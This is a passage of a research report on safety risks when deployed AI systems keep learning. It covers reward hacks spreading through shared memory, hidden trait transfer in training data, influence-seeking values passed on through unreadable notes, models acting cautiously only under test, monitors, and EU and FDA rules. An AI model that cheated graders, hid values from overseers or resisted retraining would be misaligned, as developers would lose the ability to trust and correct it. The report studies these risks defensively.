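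The experiments are therefore strong evidence of imitation within a session but weak evidence of continual learning. This result probably depends on what the memory keeps. The notes passed to the fresh agent left out most of what had influenced the first one. A full history would keep both the cheat and its "accepted" label visible during later tasks. Training on accepted work could be even worse, since it would directly reward the cheat. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat in a shared memory or a training set would produce lasting misbehaviour.

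### Faulty entries in a shared memory

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested whether reward hacking can spread through a shared memory. They first trained small open models on programming tasks with a grader that a program could fool, and the models learned to make the grader pass code that didn't work. They then paired one of these models with a model without that training. In each of twelve rounds, both models worked on the same new problem, and both programs and their grades went into a memory that the second model could read later.

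The table shows how often the second agent fooled the grader in the same way. The first column of results comes from a simpler test, in which the second agent read ten of the faulty agent's passing programs before writing its own.

| Second agent's model | After reading ten programs | With a shared memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 4.3% |
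| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 11.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The rates were lower with the shared memory, probably because it also held the second agent's own honest work. A low rate doesn't always mean that a model is safe. GPT-5.5 hardly ever used the trick on its first attempt, but it did so in up to a quarter of cases when that attempt failed and it kept getting error reports.

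A faulty agent can also gain influence because its record looks good. When Hu and colleagues had different models assign tasks among four agents, several of the models chose the cheating agent more often than an honest version of it. Any system that shares a memory with that agent would then encounter more of its work.

Unintentional errors also contaminate memories. Huang and Ma found harmful claims in the memories of single agents. If many copies share a memory store, each such claim can mislead all of them.

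### Traits hidden in training data

A trait can also pass from one model to another through data that shows no sign of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything except numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes starts naming the cat as its favourite animal.

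In the original experiments, this largely required the teacher and student to start from the same base model. To see why, suppose one weight slightly affects both which animals a model favours and which digits it produces. This weight is 1.00 in the shared base model and 1.10 in a teacher that favours cats. A student that learns to reproduce the teacher's digits will move its weight towards 1.10, which will also change which animals it favours. In a model with different training, the weights that control those digits would have no particular connection with cats.

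Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical account, which *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises. In a simple version, the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change Δ, and the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. That step is approximately

ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is the step size and J describes how each output responds to each weight. To find out whether the student moves towards the teacher, multiply the step by Δ:

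Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖².

This is a square times a positive number, so it can't be negative. A small training step therefore can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the training text is about.

Later studies disagree about whether the models must share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57–80% of its answers, but the Llama student did in only a few percent. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* concludes that the models need not share initial weights, training data, size or design. A shared starting point therefore seems to make the effect much stronger without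 being necessary.

The effect is also fragile. When Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model with its usual standing instructions in the context window, it chose the wolf 50.4% of the time. Without those instructions it did so 12.9% of the time, not far above its original 8.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that the effect doesn't need adapters, but its models had no chat training, which may explain the difference.

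Useful abilities can spread the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model became better at counting letters by training on a more skilled teacher's answers to general instructions. Hidden behaviours that appear only after a certain trigger also passed from teacher to student. A developer who blocked this transfer completely would therefore lose some useful skills as well as the faults.

Copies of a deployed model have the same starting point, so training one on another's outputs meets the condition, and a filter for harmful content would have nothing to remove. However, the experiments took all their data from a teacher with the trait, whereas one faulty copy would supply only a tiny share of the data pooled from thousands of copies. Rewriting the data may also help, since *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the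 text destroyed the signal in earlier work. But if another model does the rewriting, the developer loses some of the protection against forgetting that comes from training a model on its own words.

### Do values that seek influence spread best?

The cases so far involve habits that spread because other agents imitate them or train on them. Alex Mallen, an AI safety researcher, is more worried about values that give a system a reason to spread them. The argument, in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, goes roughly like this:

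1. Developers will give AI systems long-term memory that many copies share, because it is useful.
2. Copies of one model can behave differently in different situations, so a few may sometimes act on values that the others don't.
3. If those values include a wish for long-term influence, the copy has a reason to pass them on to later copies. A copy that only wants to finish its current task has no such reason.
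4. Values that seek influence will therefore become more common over time, and many of them are dangerous.

Mallen imagines an AI that dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does nothing important about this, but occasionally it leaves a note in a memory that people can't read, encouraging later copies to care more. Over many rounds, the concern might grow strong enough for the system to try to take power from the company. Tests before release would have shown that the system almost never acted on this dislike.

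The first premise is already partly true, and the experiments on teams support the second. There is some evidence for the third from chatbots. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes "spiral personas", characters that some chatbots adopted in long conversations. While playing these characters, the chatbots persuaded users to post text online that would bring out the same character in other chats. In the documented cases where models tried to influence other models' training data, the models were playing characters that valued their own survival or replication. However, people are more likely to notice characters that try to spread, so these cases don't show how often other traits spread unnoticed.

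Experiments give the third premise mixed support. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to write messages that combined an idea with a request to pass it on. Some of these messages survived ten handovers between agents whose context windows were wiped in between. But harmful ideas, such as AI supremacy, generally spread less well than harmless ones, such as a love of whales. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often refused because they treated self-copying instructions as suspicious in themselves, so an visible request to spread can make a message less likely to be passed on.

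The ideas also changed as they spread. One message about American dominance ended up as a remark about the agents' own operating system. Agents kept passing such messages on even after the original idea had faded. This partly supports Mallen, since the messages that lasted were effective at getting agents to copy them, but their content often became milder.

In Vaid's experiments, agents copied a cheat because it worked, and the cheating agent's attempts to spread it made no visible difference. When that agent recommended its method in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when it said nothing.

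A critic in the discussion of *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* expects this pattern to continue, with careless work and cheating spreading before any desire for power does. The critic argues that written memories face weaker selection after a model is released than its weights do in training, so if training didn't produce a desire for power, selection among memories probably won't either. Memories that help with the next task would also outcompete those that serve a long-term plan.

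During training, almost nothing a system does matters after the episode ends. Once released, it may return to the same project after its next update, so it has a reason to protect its current aims from that update. For example, an assistant working on safety research might behave well under observation to avoid being retrained to pursue only a high score.

For written notes and current models, the evidence favours the critic. Mallen calls the risk "currently speculative" and knows of no clear examples, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found no very successful spread on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The risk is harder to dismiss for weight updates and for memories that people can't read. In those cases, a copy wouldn't get a visible request that it could refuse, so tests with written messages are weak evidence of what would happen.

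### When a fault dies out

Let R be the average number of other agents to which each faulty agent passes a fault before someone catches it. If ten agents start with the fault and R is 0.8, they pass it to eight more, those eight pass it to about six, and so on. The expected total is

10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 agents.

A fault spreads if each affected agent passes it to more than one other agent on average (R above 1), and dies out if R is below 1. If R is 2 and 10 agents start with the fault, the next two steps add 20 and 40 new cases, and the tenth adds 10,240, provided that many agents are left.

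R is the number of agents that each faulty agent reaches, multiplied by the chance that each of them adopts the fault and passes it on. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains, agents passed on a message in 55% of meetings if they had saved it in a file they always loaded, and in 17% if they had saved it elsewhere. At those rates, the message would keep spreading if each agent met at least two others in the first case, or at least six in the second. A short warning about self-spreading ideas reduced the chance of passing the message on almost to zero.

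Hu and colleagues derive a similar threshold for agents that learn from each other's passing programs. Each agent reads *k* earlier programs. Let θ be the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and *u* the chance that it produces some other passing program when none is. While cheats are rare, their share of the passing programs changes at each step by a factor of

R = kθ / u.

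Suppose k = 5 and θ = 0.1. On easy problems, with u = 0.8, R is about 0.6 and the cheating dies out. On hard problems, with u = 0.3, R is about 1.7 and the cheating spreads, because there are fewer honest programs to crowd it out. Hu and colleagues estimated R at 3.4 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3) for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems when the cheats came with comments that justified them. Without such comments, R was below 1. When they mixed in enough honest programs to make up about half of the candidates, the cheating declined.

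Checking entries and limiting sharing both lower R, but they differ in how much they also reduce the spread of useful lessons. In the invented example below, each lesson normally reaches 20 copies, of which 10% adopt a faulty lesson and 15% adopt a useful one. The check blocks 60% of faulty lessons and, by mistake, 20% of useful ones.

| Policy | R for the fault | R for the useful lesson | Steps until the useful lesson gains 10,000 copies in one step |
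| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share everything with 20 copies | 2.0 | 3.0 | 9 |
| Check entries first | 0.8 | 2.4 | 11 |
| Share with only 8 copies | 0.8 | 1.2 | 51 |

Both measures stop the fault, but limiting sharing slows the useful lesson far more because it restricts all lessons equally. If useful lessons were less persuasive than faulty ones, limiting sharing enough to stop the faulty ones would also stop the useful ones.

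Even the check may do less than the table suggests. If agents always read the same number of entries, every useful entry that it blocks makes the remaining faulty ones more prominent. In that case, Hu and colleagues show, the new value is

R × (share of faulty entries that pass the check) / (share of useful entries that pass).

With the figures above, this is 2 × 0.4/0.8 = 1, so the fault would no longer clearly die out. A check that rejected half of everything would not change R. In their tests, AI reviewers stopped most cheats, but the strictest also rejected some genuine solutions.

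The threshold doesn't protect a system with one central store. If 10,000 copies read the same faulty entry and 10% adopt it, 1,000 copies become faulty in one step, even if none of them passes it on. A weight update could affect all 10,000. The developer could give each new lesson to 100 copies first, which would limit the initial damage to about ten copies, but the other 9,900 would have to wait for useful lessons too. Mallen suggests keeping several independent memory banks, clearing memories periodically, and using copies without access to the shared memory as monitors. Separate banks and clearing both lose some useful experience, and a monitor without the memories may not know enough to recognise a bad action.

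Waiting for more evidence, as Huang and Ma's RIKA does, should help against false beliefs, because later results will contradict many of them. It would not help against a cheat that the grader keeps accepting, since each new pass would count as further evidence for it. Vaid therefore suggests labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

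## How can a system be tested if it changes after the test?

A safety test measures the version of a system that the testers had. If the system keeps learning, its users soon have a different version, and the result may no longer apply. Developers can simulate how a system is likely to change before release. They can also design the learning so that each change is small, readable or easy to reverse. Several of these measures work in experiments, but there is little evidence yet on how well they work together over months of real use.

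### How a test result goes out of date

Suppose a safety review takes two weeks and the developer releases new weights every five hours, the fastest rate that Jackson and colleagues report for Composer. Two weeks is 336 hours, so

336 / 5 ≈ 67

versions pass before the result arrives. If the developer waits for a review before each release, users get one update instead of 67. Cursor's automatic tests fit inside the five-hour cycle, but some questions take longer to answer. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, experts have to probe it with increasingly sophisticated requests.

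There are even more versions if each customer's copy learns separately. A thousand firms whose assistants update once a day would produce 14,000 versions in two weeks. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test every version thoroughly.

How much the system has changed matters more than the number of versions, since 67 tiny corrections might change nothing important. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how larger changes could build up in an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security flaws, and writes secure code by default. Over the next six months, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for good reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses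 a request, and because most of these users turn out to be legitimate, it learns to refuse less often. It may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and answer them more cautiously than other questions. By then the original results are out of date and a new test might be misleading, even though nobody has attacked the system.

Real agents can change this way quickly. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents in a simulated household after every 20 steps of learning. The agents' memories came only from harmless tasks, but the share of attacks that succeeded rose sharply in the early steps and stayed high. No model returned to its original level of safety, and in runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept getting worse.

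A short trial before release would have shown the early drop but not the continued decline in the longer runs. The right length for a trial depends on how a system changes, which a developer may not know in advance.

### Testing paths instead of snapshots

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing the paths a system might take as it learns. They describe a system at any moment by its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do, such as refusing certain requests or telling the truth). This description is somewhat like a personality profile, since it covers a few lasting traits instead of the system's full history. It leaves out some things that matter, such as a password the system has memorised or a tool it has permission to use.

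Before release, testers would put many copies of the system through long simulated histories. They could write the tasks themselves, use simulated users who react to what the system does, or let the system choose some of its own tasks. At regular intervals, they would pause learning, test each copy's capabilities and propensities, and then resume learning. The results would show which capabilities and propensities the system can develop, how likely ordinary use is to make it dangerous, and how much effort an attacker would need to make it so.

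Developers could use the same histories to train a second system to forecast changes after release. Each training example would pair a copy's state and its next experiences with the profile that testers later measured. If the forecast for a real customer's copy looked bad, or became very uncertain, the developer could step in before harm occurred. Researchers have built a simple forecaster of this kind for changes within a single session, but forecasting over months is still a proposal.

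*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small version of the simulated histories. Its agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. In each of 48 sequences, an agent did five ordinary tasks and could update its standing instructions, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then switched off learning and gave the agent five safety tests. They gave the same tests to a copy that had never learned, so they could tell whether learning had caused a failure.

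Across three models, learning raised the share of test tasks that the agents completed from 35.7% to 47.2%. But the agents that had learned failed 316 of the 720 safety tests, while unchanged copies failed none. These numbers exaggerate the usual risk, because an automated search looked for histories that led to failure and favoured tests that the unchanged copy passed. Among all the candidate tests the search tried, the agents that had learned failed 32% and the unchanged copies 24%. Even that gap may be larger than in normal use, since the search was designed to widen it. The experiment is good evidence that testers can find unsafe histories before release, but it doesn't show how often such histories would occur.

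### Why the path may be hard to predict

Forecasting works only if similar experiences have similar effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that this may not be true. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny differences grow exponentially. If the gap between two copies doubled every day, a forecast would stay useful for about

log₂(largest acceptable error / error in the first measurement)

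days. With an acceptable error of 0.1 and a first measurement accurate to 0.001, that is 6.6 days. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely would add only ten more days. The doubling time here is invented, and nobody knows whether learning assistants behave like this.

A system might also settle into one of several stable patterns, depending on where it starts. For example, an assistant's early notes affect which notes it reads and writes later, so a slight preference could keep reinforcing itself. Testers who started every simulation near a good pattern would miss the bad ones. Even if 300 simulated histories all ended well, the true rate of bad endings could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence), which would mean 1,000 bad outcomes among 100,000 customers. That estimate assumes the simulations resemble real use, but an attacker would deliberately choose experiences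 unlike the simulated ones.

These problems are much easier to demonstrate than to rule out, because one pair of nearly identical copies that end up behaving very differently can show sensitivity to small differences, but no number of well-behaved pairs can prove that it never occurs. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want researchers to start collecting evidence from today's agents with memory and use it to design more predictable systems.

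Long histories are also expensive to simulate. An agent that does ten tasks a day for six months, or about 125 working days, completes 1,250 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 with the KEEL memory system costs $0.80 a task, so one such history would cost $1,000 and 300 would cost $300,000, not counting the simulated users and the tests. A large developer could afford this for a major release but not for every update.

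Making the histories realistic may be harder than paying for them. A developer can quickly fill a memory store with invented notes, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that it is much harder to reproduce chains of cause and effect that develop over months, in which a note from March might lead to a decision in April and a habit by June. Companies may skip this and hope that tests of a fresh copy are informative enough. The essay expresses cautious optimism that such tests will be if the system learns through text and can't change much from the tested version.

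### Limiting how far updates can go

Bounded updates keep the system close to its tested snapshot, so the test result stays roughly valid. The developer has to decide how to measure that distance. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible output:

D = Σ p(y) log (p(y) / q(y)),

where p(y) is the tested model's probability for output *y* and q(y) is the updated model's.

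Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained models on new tasks by several methods and measured how much their other skills declined. KL divergence on the new task, a measure of how far a model's outputs had shifted from the original model's, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among language models and 96% in a small image network. The size of the change in the weights was not a consistent predictor. This suggests that developers should limit changes in behaviour rather than changes in the weights. It also means they can estimate forgetting without keeping the old training data.

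However, KL divergence does not distinguish dangerous changes from harmless ones. Suppose the tested model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time and the updated one refuses it 90% of the time. The divergence is only 0.07, although the model now complies ten times as often. Now suppose the tested model uses two equivalent phrases equally often, and the updated one uses one of them 70% of the time. This change is harmless, but the divergence is 0.09. A limit strict enough to prevent the dangerous change would also prevent the harmless one.

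Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, measured how much such a limit hinders learning. They trained a model on insecure code or harmful advice and checked whether it also misbehaved on unrelated questions. They then tested whether models could still learn harmless tasks under the same limit. One task was arithmetic with the symbols' meanings swapped, and another was answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers.

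| Protection during training | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Score on swapped arithmetic | Score on Faroese questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.8% | 30.0% | 41.6% |
| Penalty on KL divergence | 1.6% | 0.0% | 44.6% |
| 5% selected safety examples | 1.0% | 36.1% | 40.3% |

The penalty almost eliminated the misbehaviour, but it also stopped the model from learning rules that contradicted what it already knew. The penalty didn't hurt learning in Faroese. In a separate test with reinforcement learning, it lowered a model's mathematics score from 90.7% to 87.7%. A penalty like this may suit an assistant that is learning a client's preferences but seriously hinder one that has to learn unfamiliar rules. Mixing in safety examples worked better in these tests, although it doesn't limit how far the model can drift over hundreds of updates.

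In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) also found that an overall limit was either too weak to preserve refusals or too strong to allow learning. They instead kept the probabilities steady for a small set of tokens that matter for refusals, such as "cannot". Models trained this way complied with 6–9% of harmful requests on one test and 14–30% on another, and learned their new tasks about as well as models without the restriction. But this method protects the wording of refusals, so it would not affect an agent that never refuses anything but has learned to skip a security check.

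A developer also has to apply any limit throughout the learning process. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model could become unsafe halfway through and recover by the end without any user encountering the unsafe version. If a system learns while in use, users could encounter that version. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* therefore requires the model to stay inside a safe region at every step. Measuring this directly takes a lot of work, because the developer has to retest the model's safety after many small changes to its weights.

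Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest a contractive update rule, which pulls copies with different experiences back towards each other. This would prevent small differences from growing, but useful lessons could fade too. In the simplest version, if each update shrank existing differences by 10%, 12% of a lesson's effect would remain after 20 more updates unless the system kept relearning it.

### Updates that people can read

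A legible update is one people can read and check, such as a written note. Reviewers can look for dangerous lessons before the agent uses them, and a bad note is much easier to remove than a change to the weights. A system limited to legible updates would go without the skills that are hard to put into words, and reviewers' time would limit how quickly it could learn.

An update can be readable and still unsafe. In *SEABench*, agents that changed their tools and skills failed 56% of safety tests, compared with 39% for agents that changed their standing instructions and 37% for agents that changed their memory. One agent wrote a tool that hid personal details only when the agent asked it to, although it should have hidden them by default. People could have read the code, but to catch the problem they would have had to notice that this default was missing.

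Das and colleagues also built a monitor that read one model's written reasoning for signs of danger. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% of those from tools. When the fault was inside a tool, the agent's reasoning could still look harmless. A developer would need to test the tools separately, for example by running each new one on fake personal data.

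Weight updates might also become partly interpretable. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests identifying the internal features that produce refusals and checking after each batch of updates that they still work. If there were 50 such features, checking them could be much faster than trying thousands of requests, and it might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods for examining a model's internals rely on the model staying fixed, and researchers have no mature way to follow a feature through a million updates.

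### Checking each update before release

A developer can compare each proposed update with the current version on a fixed set of questions instead of reviewing the whole system again. The obvious rule is to accept any update that scores higher. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) tested this rule against stricter ones on agents that rewrote their own prompts, memory and workflows. Each agent proposed 30 updates, and the researchers used separate questions to check which updates really helped. The table gives averages over three benchmarks and two models.

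| Rule for accepting updates | Accepted updates that didn't help | Helpful updates accepted | Final gain in score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any higher score | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 points |
| PACE, which limits errors in each round | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 points |
| SGM-B, which limits the chance of any error in all rounds | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| TRUST, the new method | 2.8% | 14.3% | 24.8 points |

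Nearly half the updates accepted under the simple rule were useless or harmful. TRUST rejected most of the helpful updates, yet its agents ended up slightly better because they rarely lost what they had gained. Strictness therefore reduces learning less than the rejection rate suggests, but only up to a point, since SGM-B was so strict that it accepted no updates.

TRUST keeps a running measure of evidence for each update. The measure starts at 1, rises when the new version does well on a question and falls when the new version does badly. The system accepts the update if the measure reaches 1/α, where α is the error rate allowed for that test. At α = 0.05, the threshold is 20, and an unacceptable update should reach it at most 5% of the time.

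Over many updates, such errors add up. If 67 bad updates each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − 0.95⁶⁷ ≈ 97%.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) deals with this by giving each update a shrinking share of a fixed total allowance for error. If the total were 5% and each share were half the one before, the tenth update would get about 0.005% and would need an evidence score of roughly 20,000, so learning would almost stop. TRUST instead limits the proportion of accepted updates that are bad, so each accepted update adds some allowance for later ones.

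TRUST's formal guarantee is weaker than its results. With the experiment's settings, it guarantees only that, on average, at most 30% of accepted updates lower the true score by ten points or more. That would be far too loose for a test of whether a system helps with weapons. The benchmarks measured question answering and programming, so they don't show that such rules can preserve safety.

Using the same questions every time makes versions easy to compare, but the updates may come to suit those questions. In one setting, 23% of the updates that TRUST accepted without a correction for this didn't help. With a strong correction, all the updates it accepted helped, but it accepted fewer good ones. A system could also learn from the test itself, which Das and colleagues prevented by switching off learning during tests. A system like CodeBot could still learn elsewhere what tests look like, so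 testers also need some secret questions that they replace from time to time. Replacing questions makes it harder to tell whether the system has changed or the test has.

Releasing an update to a few users first, known as a staged release, can catch problems that no test covers. But everyone else has to wait for the benefit, and rare faults take a long time to appear. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 sessions, a developer needs about 30,000 sessions. A hundred copies that each handle ten sessions a day would take a month to reach that number. With updates every five hours, a staged release can catch common faults but not rare ones, unless the first group is very large.

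### Going back to an earlier version

If a fault gets through, the developer can restore a snapshot from before it appeared, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. The snapshots need a manageable amount of storage. Sixty-seven full copies of a model with a trillion weights would take up about 134 terabytes, and copies that differ only in their notes or small adapters would need far less.

The developer also has to find the last good version. If the fault persisted once it appeared, the developer could test the middle version and keep halving the range, finding the last good one among 67 versions in at most seven tests. This is quick if an automatic test can detect the fault, but seven two-week reviews would take more than three months.

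Restoring a snapshot discards every useful lesson learned since it was taken, unless the developer can replay those lessons. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* reduces a similar loss by keeping the best piece of work an agent has produced, even if the change to the agent that led to that work is rejected. Restoration also doesn't undo what has already left the system. Other copies may have saved the bad lesson in their notes, and another model may have trained on the system's outputs.

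Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest pausing learning or restoring a snapshot whenever forecasts become unreliable, before a fault appears. In the earlier example, where forecasts stayed reliable for 6.6 days, the system would need a thorough new test or a reset about once a week. An assistant that lost its experience every week would be little better than a frozen one, so the method is practical only if the system stays predictable for much longer or the tests are quick.

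A company could also keep its most freely learning system in-house and release tested snapshots of it as often as its reviews allow. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this plausible. What the system learned would reach customers only after a review, and the company's staff would work with a more capable system that had passed fewer tests. If open-source developers released clearly better systems with no such limits, the company might feel pressure to do the same.

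### Why filtering the original training data protects less

Developers can remove dangerous material, such as detailed work on biological weapons, from a model's training data before training. This is one of the best protections for models whose weights anyone can download and retrain. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering made models more than ten times as resistant to such tampering as the best safeguards added after training. An attacker would also need good material to teach the model what it lacks, which could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help.

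In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made relearning even harder by suppressing a subject during training as well as filtering it out. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much medical text as one protected by filtering alone. The method delays relearning but doesn't prevent it.

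A frozen model can read dangerous material in its context window, but it can absorb only a limited amount before the session ends. A system that learns from its work can keep what it reads and build on it for months. If many copies pooled what they read, they would relearn a filtered subject even sooner. As an invented example, suppose a filtered model needs 10 million tokens to relearn a subject, and suppression raises this to 200 million. One copy that reads a million relevant tokens a day would need 10 days without suppression and 200 days with it. A thousand copies that pooled what they read would need about 14 minutes and 5 hours, respectively.

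A developer could also screen the data the system learns from after release. This is harder than screening a customer's fine-tuning data, which arrives all at once, because an attacker could spread harmful material over hundreds of conversations that each look like ordinary chemistry tutoring. Legible updates help because a filter can check what the system has saved, and the pieces may be easier to recognise once they are together. The developer could switch off learning for whole subjects, but then a hospital's assistant might learn nothing from its work on infectious diseases.

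## What do laws and company rules require when a deployed system changes?

Most rules for AI require the main checks before release, and again only if the developer makes a large enough change. The European Union's AI Act explicitly covers systems that learn after sale, but that part will not apply until late 2027 or 2028. Company safety frameworks mostly rely on the company to notice that a model has changed. Under recent proposals for slowing AI development, learning during deployment would be detected only if someone kept testing the version in use.

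### Planned and unplanned changes in the EU

The AI Act's strictest requirements cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The European Commission's *Article 3*, a page of its online guide to the Act, defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

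The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, automatic changes to how a system works do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the assessment covered them. The binding clause, which myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces, also requires the technical documentation to describe them.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, applies this test to a retailer whose software ranks outside applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, and adds attendance records and video analysis, the change is probably substantial. Retraining it on the last twelve months of applications is harder to classify, because that might slightly shift how well it performs for different demographic groups. The retailer could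 also alter the system's risks just by changing the scoring weights and the shortlist cut-off, without new data or code.

Much depends on what the provider wrote in the first assessment, so providers have a reason to describe future changes broadly. But a description like "the system will adapt to feedback" determines almost nothing in advance. A general-purpose assistant learns things that nobody chose to teach it, so it is difficult to plan for them as the exception requires.

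It may also be unclear who made the change. Under the Act, a customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its legal provider and take on the provider's duties. But when a system learns from a customer's work using a method supplied by the original provider, the definition of a substantial modification does not settle which of them modified it.

Providers of high-risk systems that learn after sale must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if hiring software favours graduates of one university, an employer might hire more of them, and the software would then learn from those hires to favour them further. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale and correct problems, whether or not a change counts as substantial.

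As of December 2026, none of these high-risk provisions binds providers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, says that late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities made compliance harder than expected. According to CERRE, the provisions will now apply from late 2027 or 2028.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A company could therefore let an experimental system learn in-house for months. Using it for the company's ordinary work might end the exemption, because the Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. CERRE wants the Commission to clarify where that boundary lies.

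### General-purpose models

Models such as Claude and GPT have no single intended purpose, so the EU AI Act sets separate duties for their providers. These duties began to apply in August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation up to date, and those with the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

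The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat everything the original provider does to a model after its first large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so an update does not create a new model and the provider's duties continue through every version. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training computation.

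A customer's copy could learn for a very long time without reaching that threshold. Suppose the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so that the threshold is 10²⁵. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. If the model uses 100 billion weights per token and learns from 10 billion tokens of the customer's work each year, that comes to

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁰ = 6 × 10²¹ operations a year.

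The customer would cross the threshold after about 1,700 years. Written notes would add nothing to the total, however much they changed the system's behaviour.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models is better suited to gradual learning. Companies that sign its safety chapter, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agree to update their risk report when a model's abilities or tendencies change materially. For their most capable models, they also agree to update it at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed.

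### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has taken advance approval of changes much further. In 2022, Congress gave it the power to approve "predetermined change control plans", and in December 2024 the agency published final guidance on these plans for AI devices. In a plan, the maker describes the specific changes it intends to make and how it will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. The maker also assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan with the device, the maker can release changes that follow it without a new application.

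For hypothetical software that looks for strokes on brain scans, the plan might allow retraining every three months on images from new types of scanner. Each new version would have to find at least 90% of the strokes in a separate set of scans, or the maker would keep the old version. Teaching the software to find tumours would fall outside the plan. The plan should also specify how many stroke scans the test uses, because with 400, chance typically moves a 90% score by about 1.5 percentage points.

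Even a well-tested change to one system can cause problems in others that rely on it. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's surgical risk, a second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first provider releases a planned update that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The other two systems have not changed, but the estimates they receive now mean something different, so the alarms may become less reliable.

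Some of this approach would carry over to general-purpose models. A developer could state in advance which data a model may learn from, which tests each update must pass, how much its refusals may weaken, and when to restore an earlier snapshot. An independent body could check that the developer had followed the plan.

The FDA's narrow list of changes would not suit a general-purpose assistant, which may learn about a build system and a tax return on the same day. Stroke software has one task and an obvious measure of success. CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually lack an assessed baseline to compare a change with. Weight updates can also alter unrelated behaviour, so testing only the intended change would not be enough. A plan would work best for an agent that does one job, such as processing invoices, and learns through notes that people can read.

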